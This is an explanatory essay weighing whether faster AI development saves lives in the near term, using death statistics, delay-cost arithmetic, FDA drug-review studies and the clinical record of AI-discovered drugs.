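# Does Faster AI Development Save Lives on Balance in the Near Term?

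## What does it mean to say that faster AI saves lives?

The claim that faster AI saves lives is about timing. People who make it expect advanced AI to bring cures, cheaper goods and higher incomes, and conclude that delaying it lets people die in the meantime. The investor Marc Andreessen put it bluntly in an October 2023 manifesto, writing, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." According to Fortune (2023), he went on to call deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, a form of murder. Executives of AI companies usually make the point more gently, by talking about a cure for cancer. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the race between those companies, counts that promise among their most common arguments and says it implies that whoever slows AI down is letting people die.

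The debate over slowing AI was hypothetical for some years, but in 2026 people inside the industry began asking for a real slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The same month the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people at nearly every intellectual task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If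 delaying AI leads to more deaths, then a slowdown of the kind these people discuss would too.

### The argument in steps

1. About 170,000 people die every day.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, mainly by speeding up medical research.
3. If such AI arrives a day later, the treatments that depend on it arrive a day later too.
4. So each day of delay costs the lives that those treatments would have saved in a day.

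The death toll is the best-established part of the claim that faster AI saves lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 170,000 deaths a day, which matches UN population data. Statistics Times (2025), working from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024 and about 63.14 million for 2025, or 172,975 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, compare the 2025 toll with a world population of about 8.2 billion, which means roughly one person in 130 dies each year. The 2024 and 2025 figures are projections because the UN's estimates run only to 2023. Our World in Data (2024) expects the next update in July 2027.

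Annual deaths are rising even though people live longer, because the world's population is growing and aging. Deaths reached a low of 46.06 million in 1962, and the UN projects 122.9 million for 2100. It expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17 per cent in 1995. Progress has still cut death rates sharply in the past. Life expectancy at birth has risen from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today, IPS News reports from UN data, and infant deaths have fallen from 138 to 26 per 1,000 births.

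*The costs of caution*, by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, is an early and careful account of how AI could prevent deaths on a large scale. It estimates that 150,000 people die each day and calls nearly all of those deaths preventable in some sense, given good enough medical technology. It argues that tens of thousands of top biomedical scientists are at work today, and that AI able to do the same work might be equivalent to hundreds of millions of them, more than a thousand times the present effort. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI. It still favours going slowly because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seems too high, though the writer has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few extra years.

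Preventing a death means postponing it, and the number of years gained varies widely. A vaccine that protects an infant may add seventy years of life, while a heart drug for an 85-year-old may add two. Health economists therefore count life-years, and often quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which give less weight to a year in poor health. A daily death toll counts all deaths equally. As more deaths occur after 80, preventing one will add fewer years of life on average, unless AI also helps to slow ageing.

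Critics mostly question the step from AI to patients. A model may suggest a drug in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it on people, manufacture it and pay for it. Bostrom, who mostly favours speed, concedes that large falls in mortality would probably come slowly even with AI close to human level, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach the whole world. A reader of *The costs of caution* objected that cures for many of the worst diseases already exist, and people go without them because they cannot pay. Where trials or money limit how soon patients are treated, a day's delay in AI delays treatment by less than a day. A day's delay could lead to at most 170,000 deaths, and to that many only if AI, on its arrival, stopped every death in the world.

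### Who argues for speed, and who against

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for faster AI development because he expects it to bring the billions of people alive today faster medical advances, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He gives the distant future little weight because he thinks nobody can predict it.

Bostrom, long known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, compares humanity in a 2026 paper to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. Delaying AI likewise means deaths that opponents of AI tend to leave out. His calculations, which count only people already alive, often favour going ahead even at a high risk of catastrophe.

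Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the same essay, he urges companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Emma Pierson is an AI professor whom Amodei mentored when she was a student. She carries a mutation that brings a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so she has more to gain than most people from a quick cure. In her Atlantic article *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she nevertheless hopes that AI development will be delayed. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon and thinks institutions are not ready for its other effects.

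In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He criticizes Bostrom's paper and an essay that Amodei published before the call for a slower pace. He objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and the consent of the people whose lives are at stake.

### Acceleration, delay and their costs

Acceleration means making AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would, and a slowdown or delay is the reverse. Neither term specifies an absolute speed. The policy writer Dean Ball signed the July statement, and according to a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signers Ball knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one. Compared with mid-2026, that would be a speed-up. A commenter called titotal pressed Barnett on the same ambiguity,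 asking how fast AI progress should go and what should change to get it there.

It also matters which AI speeds up. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Another commenter on Barnett's essay suggested accelerating specialised scientific tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing the general systems that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents able to stand in for human workers would do far more for health, since medical progress depends on a whole economy of discovery, manufacture and delivery. He added that the usefulness of such agents is what makes them dangerous. If he is right, slowing the dangerous systems would also delay the large gains. The commenter's view implies that slowing frontier AI would cause fewer deaths than the plain argument suggests.

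The near term means roughly the next ten years. That includes the period in which Amodei hopes for cures but excludes most of the benefits in the boldest forecasts, such as an end to aging.

The gross delay cost is the value of the benefits people lose when AI arrives later, without subtracting the harms that waiting avoids. It is easy to confuse with the net effect, which is the benefits minus the harms of a given change in pace. Andreessen's sentence is only about the gross delay cost.

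Two trades from Barnett show how much the subtraction matters. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Rough arithmetic supports both choices. A one-year delay would lose at most about 63 million lives, while cutting extinction risk by ten points would prevent 820 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. A ten-year delay would lose up to 630 million lives, while a one-point cut would prevent 82 million expected deaths.

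Barnett estimates that the ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high for the coming decade, since deaths from every cause would total about 665 million even if annual deaths keep rising by three-quarters of a million a year. His rejection of the delay still holds with the lower figure, but it depends heavily on how much AI can do. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten over the decade, the delay would lose about 65 million lives before counting those it saves, and on this simple count it would save more than it loses.

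### Building, pace and deployment

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy can refuse the operation, schedule it for this year or next, or ask for one more scan once the surgeon is ready. People who ask whether to "slow down AI" may be asking about any of three similar decisions, and the daily death toll matters differently for each.

Never building advanced AI would mean giving up all its benefits, including every life it could ever save, so the loss would grow without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Few people in the present dispute want a permanent ban. Bostrom reads even Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, and the AI Futures Project thinks people can postpone its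 arrival but not prevent it.

The claim that faster AI saves lives is about pace, so a good argument against a permanent ban does not establish it. The benefits come whether AI is built a year sooner or a year later, but the date affects who is still alive to receive them. Governments and laboratories were arguing about pace in late 2026. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but on 30 November he rejected stopping or pausing development as "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international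 deal.

Testing a finished system further before deploying it usually means a delay of weeks or months, though Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour waiting years. He distinguishes the time it takes to get artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) ready to deploy from any deliberate pause after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then wait briefly before releasing it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study. A person can therefore consistently support both faster development and a cautious release.

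### The gains and harms to weigh

Earlier medical treatments are the main benefit claimed for faster AI. Another is faster economic growth, which Cotra and Piper argue could make food, shelter and medicine affordable for the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

Faster AI may also bring harms sooner or make them worse. People may lose their jobs before the new wealth reaches them. Companies in a hurry may test less and cause more accidents, the most extreme of which would be losing control of an AI system. Users may misuse AI to cause harm deliberately, and Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. Rivalry between companies or between states can make all of these harms worse and could end in war.

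Bostrom thinks that if global death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because of bioweapons, swarms of armed drones, political breakdown or a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such AI exists. An advocate of slower development could use the same forecast to argue for reaching that point later. But Amodei warns that a country which declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

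Slowing AI development also delays harms much as it delays benefits. If a slowdown moves an AI accident from 2028 to 2029 and changes nothing else, its victims gain a year of life, just as patients lose a year when a cure comes a year later. Preventing the accident requires someone to use the extra year to make the systems safer or the defences stronger. A full estimate therefore needs, for each benefit and harm, how much a change of pace shifts its timing and how much it changes its size.

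## How is the cost of delaying AI worked out?

People who estimate the gross delay cost in lives multiply four numbers:

Lives lost to delay = deaths per year × share of deaths AI could prevent × pass-through × length of the delay

The UN estimates that about 63 million people die each year. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a long-running project that estimates death and illness worldwide, puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025). The gap of about 5 per cent hardly matters here, because reasonable guesses at the share of deaths AI could prevent differ by a factor of ten or more.

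That share should include only deaths that ordinary progress would not have prevented. The GBD collaborators find that the global death rate, adjusted for age, fell by 66.6 per cent between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5 per cent a year. If that pace continues, ordinary progress will be preventing about one death in seven by the tenth year. A forecaster who credits AI with all the progress of the next decade will therefore overstate the cost of delay.

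### Pass-through and the length of the delay

Pass-through is the share of a delay in AI capability that becomes a delay in a benefit people receive. Suppose AI that can design a new drug arrives twelve months late, and a hospital network uses the wait to set up trial sites, which later saves four months. Patients get the drug eight months late, so the pass-through is two-thirds. If the drug also needs a factory that cannot open before 2032, and the design will be ready well before then on either timetable, patients lose no time and the pass-through is zero.

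Long clinical trials do not lower pass-through by themselves. If testing takes nine years whatever happens, a drug that AI designs in 2028 reaches patients in 2037, and the same drug designed in 2029 reaches them in 2038, so the whole year of delay passes through. Long trials do lower the share of deaths AI could prevent in the next ten years, because they push the benefit beyond that period. Pass-through falls when AI proposes more drugs than hospitals can test. A year's delay then mostly shortens the queue for testing, and many drugs come out when they would have anyway.

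Preventing some deaths does not depend mainly on new science. GBD researchers estimate that changing some of the main risk factors could prevent almost half of all death and disability, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Global mortality rates are declining, but are rising among young people* (2025). Better AI might still help prevent these deaths, for example by making clinics cheaper to run, but delaying a model that designs drugs would do these patients little harm.

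A pause can also delay AI by less than its own length. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months and which needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In one of Gan's examples, quadrupling the computing power spent on research doubles the speed of research. The model's equations then imply that a lab that stopped capability research for a year, and resumed with its usual share of a much larger stock of chips, would need only about 11 months to finish instead of 18, so it would arrive about five months late. A lab that lost staff or investors during the pause would catch up more slowly.

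### From 63 million lives to 1.5 million

The calculations below are illustrative and don't come from a published estimate. They assume that 63 million people would die each year without AI and that AI arrives one year late.

If AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 63 million more deaths, the number that occur in one year.

Now suppose that AI makes death rates fall one percentage point a year faster than they otherwise would. That would still be a large achievement, raising the historical rate of decline from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. AI would prevent 1 per cent of deaths in its first year, about 2 per cent in its second and nearly 10 per cent in its tenth. With a one-year delay, each of these gains would come a year later, so the share of deaths prevented would be about one percentage point lower each year. That amounts to about 0.6 million lives a year,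 or 6 million over ten years.

A shortcut gives the same answer. A one-year delay moves each year's gain into the following year, which pushes the tenth year's gain out of the decade and leaves the rest of the total unchanged. The number of lives lost to the delay over the coming decade is therefore the number AI would have saved in the tenth year without it.

| What AI does | Share of deaths prevented in year ten | Pass-through | Lives lost over ten years to a one-year delay |
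|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all deaths on arrival | 100% | 100% | 63 million |
| Halves deaths on arrival | 50% | 100% | 32 million |
| Makes death rates fall one point a year faster | 10% | 100% | 6 million |
| The same, with half the delay reaching patients | 10% | 50% | 3 million |
| The same, but starting five years after AI arrives | 5% | 100% | 3 million |
| The same, starting five years later and with half the delay reaching patients | 5% | 50% | 1.5 million |

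The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, although AI improves health in every row. The absolute difference grows with longer delays. A ten-year delay would lead to 630 million more deaths if AI ended all deaths on arrival, but about 34 million more if it made death rates fall one point a year faster, because AI would have saved few people in the early years. Counting over a longer period raises the smaller figures. If the faster decline lasted fifty years, delaying its start by one year would lead to about 25 million more deaths in total.

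Changing an assumption can reverse the conclusion. The essay *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological progress) compares a ten-year pause in AI development with no pause. Its author assumes that 60 million people die each year and that AI will end death when it arrives, so the pause leads to 600 million deaths. The author also guesses that the pause would cut the chance of AI destroying humanity from 10 to 5 per cent, which saves an expected 400 million of the world's 8 billion people. The net result of the pause is 200 million lives lost.

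One reader asked what would happen if AI only halved the death rate. The pause would then lose 300 million lives and save 400 million. With the essay's other numbers unchanged, pausing saves more lives than it loses if AI would prevent fewer than two-thirds of deaths. The author said that an instant end to death was a simplification and that the cures would probably take no more than ten years, but ten years is as long as the pause.

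### What the sums leave out

Subtracting AI's harms from the gross cost of delay is difficult because some harms depend on time and others on progress. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability however long the gain takes. A slowdown spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds to the danger from models in use and leaves the danger from new ones unchanged, unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

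In Gan's scenario, a lab can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent by putting spare computing power into safety research, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. The figures depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, and the 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit, so readers have to decide how much service a given reduction in risk is worth.

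Counting deaths can also give absurd answers. Another reader of *Guys I might be an e/acc* imagined a pause that only postponed certain extinction by ten years. A count of deaths would make the pause look worse by 600 million, because people would go on dying in the meantime. But 8 billion people would each gain about ten years, or 80 billion life-years. The post's author at first accepted that the pause was worse, but later admitted to having been confused.

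Counting life-years instead of lives changes which deaths matter most. The GBD collaborators estimate that 4.67 million of the deaths in 2023, or about 8 per cent, were of children under five. If preventing a child's death added 70 years of life and preventing any other death added five, the children would account for more than half of the life-years. Vaccines and cheap medicines can already prevent many child deaths, so pass-through may be low for these deaths. If AI slowed ageing, older people would gain far more than five years each, and their share of the life-years would rise.

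During a slowdown, people would also still have the existing models. Doctors and scientists would keep finding uses for them, so some of the gains that a forecaster expects from the next generation of models would come even if that generation were delayed.

AI may also do much less for health than its developers hope. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it ends all deaths as soon as it arrives, a 40 per cent chance that it makes death rates fall one percentage point a year faster, and a 50 per cent chance that it changes nothing within ten years. The expected loss from a one-year delay is then about 8.7 million lives, of which 6.3 million come from the 10 per cent chance. Two people who agree about what AI is likely to do can therefore still give very different estimates of the loss if one of them thinks the extreme case is slightly more likely.

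### Faster drug review in the United States

Drug regulation is one field where economists have tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of moving faster. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review the evidence that it is safe and works. A slow review keeps good drugs from patients, but a hasty one may let dangerous drugs through. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA fees and the agency aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

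Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the law and its renewals. They found that faster review was worth $14 to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from unsafe drugs. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they blamed the law for every drug withdrawn for safety reasons since it took effect and assumed those drugs had helped nobody.

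On these numbers, faster review gained at least two and a half times as many life-years as it lost. But the gain in life-years was converted from a dollar figure, not counted from patients who lived longer. The conversion matches a value of $100,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the same money would equal only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, a range that includes the upper bound on the losses. Philipson and Sun compare both sides in dollars and find a gain of $18 to $31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6 to $16.6 billion.

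The upper bound may also be too low. It relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and such reports can miss most cases. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when evidence emerged that it caused heart attacks. The reports implied about 1,300 deaths from Vioxx. Epidemiologists who studied patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country, 44 per cent of them fatal, which would mean about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, that is at least 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of what faster review had gained.

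An FDA official dismissed the estimate as the product of a mathematical model, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. Even so, if it approved Vioxx because the review was rushed, the harm from that one drug could outweigh the gains from all the drugs that came out sooner.

A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of haste by comparing drugs approved just before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Fierce Healthcare reported that 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later showed severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. Carpenter stood by the study's conclusion and said the FDA's own records contained errors too, according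 to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs would noticeably change the result. In a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approval decisions piled up just before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the link in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and contained clear data errors.

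The findings of Philipson's and Carpenter's groups can both be right. Faster review may help patients on average even if reviewers make more mistakes when rushing to meet a deadline. Carpenter's comparison covers only drugs reviewed under the deadline system, so it provides little evidence on whether the system as a whole did more good than harm.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is Philipson and colleagues' method. They put gains and losses in the same unit, and where they could not measure the harm, they tried to estimate the most it could be. An estimate of the harm from delaying AI could use the same method, although the Vioxx figures show that such a limit can be far too low when the data miss most of the harm. Besides hurrying its reviewers, the FDA also received extra money from the fees for reviewing applications. The closest equivalent for AI would be to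 speed up development while paying for more safety testing. Whether companies do this when they shorten the time between model releases is a separate question.

The size of the gain from faster drug approval does not carry over to AI. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, its maker has already tested it on patients, and approving it a month sooner can put it in pharmacies about a month sooner, so pass-through is close to 100 per cent. A more capable AI model is much further from helping patients, because someone must still use it to find a treatment and then take that treatment through trials. Carpenter could also compare 314 approved drugs, some of which turned out badly, but there are no past catastrophes caused by advanced AI from which to estimate the probability of one.

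Harms from AI can also spread differently from those of a drug. Vioxx harmed people who took it, and Merck could stop selling it. An AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, for example when a criminal uses it for a cyberattack. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

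## How much has AI improved medicine and saved lives so far?

Estimates of the harm from delaying AI depend heavily on the share of deaths AI could prevent, and one way to check a guess at that share is to look at what AI has done so far. Most researchers who test AI in medicine measure a proxy for longer life, such as lung capacity or the number of cancers a scan reveals, rather than deaths. A proxy can change within months, while counting deaths takes years and many more patients. But proxies sometimes mislead. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a large trial then showed that the drugs raised the death rate.

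### How a drug reaches patients

A drug project usually begins with a target, often a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust it until it seems strong and safe enough, and test it in cells and animals. Kazimi (2026) estimates in *Evolving Drug Discovery* that this work typically takes only the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. Kazimi runs Nimbus Therapeutics, a company that discovers drugs and passes them to larger firms for late trials.

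Human testing follows in three phases. The figures below come from the FDA, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*.

| Stage | People tested | What researchers want to know | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase II | At most a few hundred patients | Does the drug show signs of helping, and what harm does it do? | A few months to 2 years | About 33% |
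| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

On these figures, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I pass Phase III. The company must then apply to the FDA for approval. Late failures cost the most. A Phase I study averages about $4 million, a Phase II study $13 million and a Phase III trial $20 million or far more, according to Santoro (2026) in the economics site ProMarket.

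### Where AI has saved time

The clearest gains come before human testing. According to Santoro, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, reports going from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, rather than the traditional four to six years, for $2.6 million. At Nimbus, software agents helped rewrite a large chemistry program in about a week, a job Kazimi thinks might once have taken months.

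A survey of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen found that AI was cutting preclinical time and costs by as much as 70 per cent, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. These are companies' accounts of their own work. Nobody has run the same project both with and without AI, so the savings are estimated by comparison with what such work usually takes.

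Even the highest figure, a 70 per cent saving in preclinical time, shortens total development by much less than 70 per cent. If a drug takes twelve years to develop, including four years of preclinical work, a 70 per cent saving brings it to patients 2.8 years sooner, and a 30 per cent saving 1.2 years sooner. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's record was 9 to 18 months to reach a candidate, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic", according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

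Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total drug development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer and companies left longer gaps between them. Most drugs that finished their trials in 2025 began development before today's AI tools existed, so these totals could not yet reflect much of the time saved in early research.

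### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. The most quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, well above the historical average, and about 40 per cent succeeded in Phase II, in line with the historical average.

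Both percentages are based on very few drugs. Jayatunga's team searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Phase I success rate is about 69 to 96 per cent, which is still above the usual historical range of 40 to 65 per cent. For Phase II, the interval is about 17 to 69 per cent, so AI could be doing much worse or much better than average.

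The data have other weaknesses. Companies apply the label "AI-discovered" differently, and they reported many of the outcomes themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out. They have a reason to announce their successes and say little about their failures.

Whether AI deserves the credit for the Phase I results is also disputed. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues note that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A safe molecule aimed at a well-understood protein may pass Phase I whether or not AI designed it.

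Newer counts point the same way. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the most recent three years, 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the others, and the two groups had matching success rates in Phase II. Roland says the AI-enabled group was fairly small because IQVIA checked that AI had played a part in each programme. Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, so the comparison does not answer Bender's objection.

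*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque and Sai-Palm for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, has a larger count of 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies. Sixty had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI services to the drug industry. These numbers don't give a success rate, because a completed trial may have failed, but they show how little evidence exists on whether the drugs work. Jayatunga's team had counted ten drugs with Phase II results by the end of 2023, so the two groups must have defined an AI drug differently.

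If the Phase I advantage is real, AI could yield nearly twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, provided that companies pay for the extra Phase II and III trials. The Boston Consulting Group estimated that an AI-designed drug has a 9 to 18 per cent chance of reaching the market, against 5 to 10 per cent for other drugs, assuming that Phase III goes as it has in the past. Santoro calls the benefit modest because it comes in the cheap early stage, which may understate its importance. Too few AI drugs have reached Phase III for anyone to observe the increase yet.

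Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, reported that researchers writing in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026 had called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The researchers found that AI had become good at identifying candidate drugs, but that these had the same difficulty in Phase II as other drugs. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, reviewed studies and industry reports up to February 2026 and likewise found that early research was faster but success in late trials was not clearly better. They put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs at about 8 to 12 per cent, within the industry's normal range.

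### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes it harder to breathe. It is the best-documented case of AI being used for both main steps of drug discovery. One Insilico program identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule that blocks it.

The company tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China in a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II. Patients randomly received the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety over 12 weeks, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to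 IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

That gain is encouraging because the disease usually gets steadily worse. But the trial's three dose groups and placebo group had only about 18 patients each, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average substantially. Lung capacity is a proxy for survival, and a 12-week trial could not show whether patients lived longer.

Insilico announced a Phase III trial in July 2026 and gave the drug to its first patient on 9 September. It plans to treat 320 people over the age of 40 for 52 weeks at 47 centres in China, again against a placebo. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well, according to AIAIAI.FYI. With 320 patients followed for a year, the trial will probably be too small to show a difference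 in deaths.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. The Japanese drug company Takeda is developing the pill to treat plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly, itchy patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive the inflammation. In two late-stage trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo.

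Takeda also tested zasocitinib against two approved pills. It beat Amgen's Otezla and then, in June 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which blocks the same protein (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14 per cent on Sotyktu. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

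These trials measured clear skin, which matters to patients in its own right. The drug would add almost nothing to a count of lives saved, because psoriasis rarely kills directly, but it would add more to a count of QALYs.

Sources disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) treated it as one, and a researcher interviewed in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credited its "AI design features" for how tightly it binds to TYK2. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. It started work with the software company Schrödinger around 2016, on a target already known to other researchers. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound the company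 identified in 2020.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, the drug will have taken about eleven years to develop, which is no faster than usual. The tools that helped find it were specialised programs that predate current chatbots. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence that slowing frontier AI today would keep medicines from patients.

### The drugs that failed

DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Exscientia, the British company that designed it with Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, said the early research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, the companies dropped the drug after Phase I despite its good safety record. The faster early research therefore did not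 lead to a new treatment for patients.

Other drugs failed when researchers tested whether they worked. BenevolentAI, also British, tested an eczema cream called BEN-2293 on 91 adults for 28 days. It was safe, but it did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals, and the company cut 180 jobs. Recursion, an American company, tested a drug for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In Phase II, the clusters shrank in half of the patients on the high dose and in 28 per cent of those on a placebo. The apparent benefit did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

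Verge Genomics tested an AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. A blood marker of nerve damage rose in patients taking the drug, though the company had hoped it would fall. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger stopped a cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I. As with zasocitinib, it is debatable whether Schrödinger's physics-based methods count as AI.

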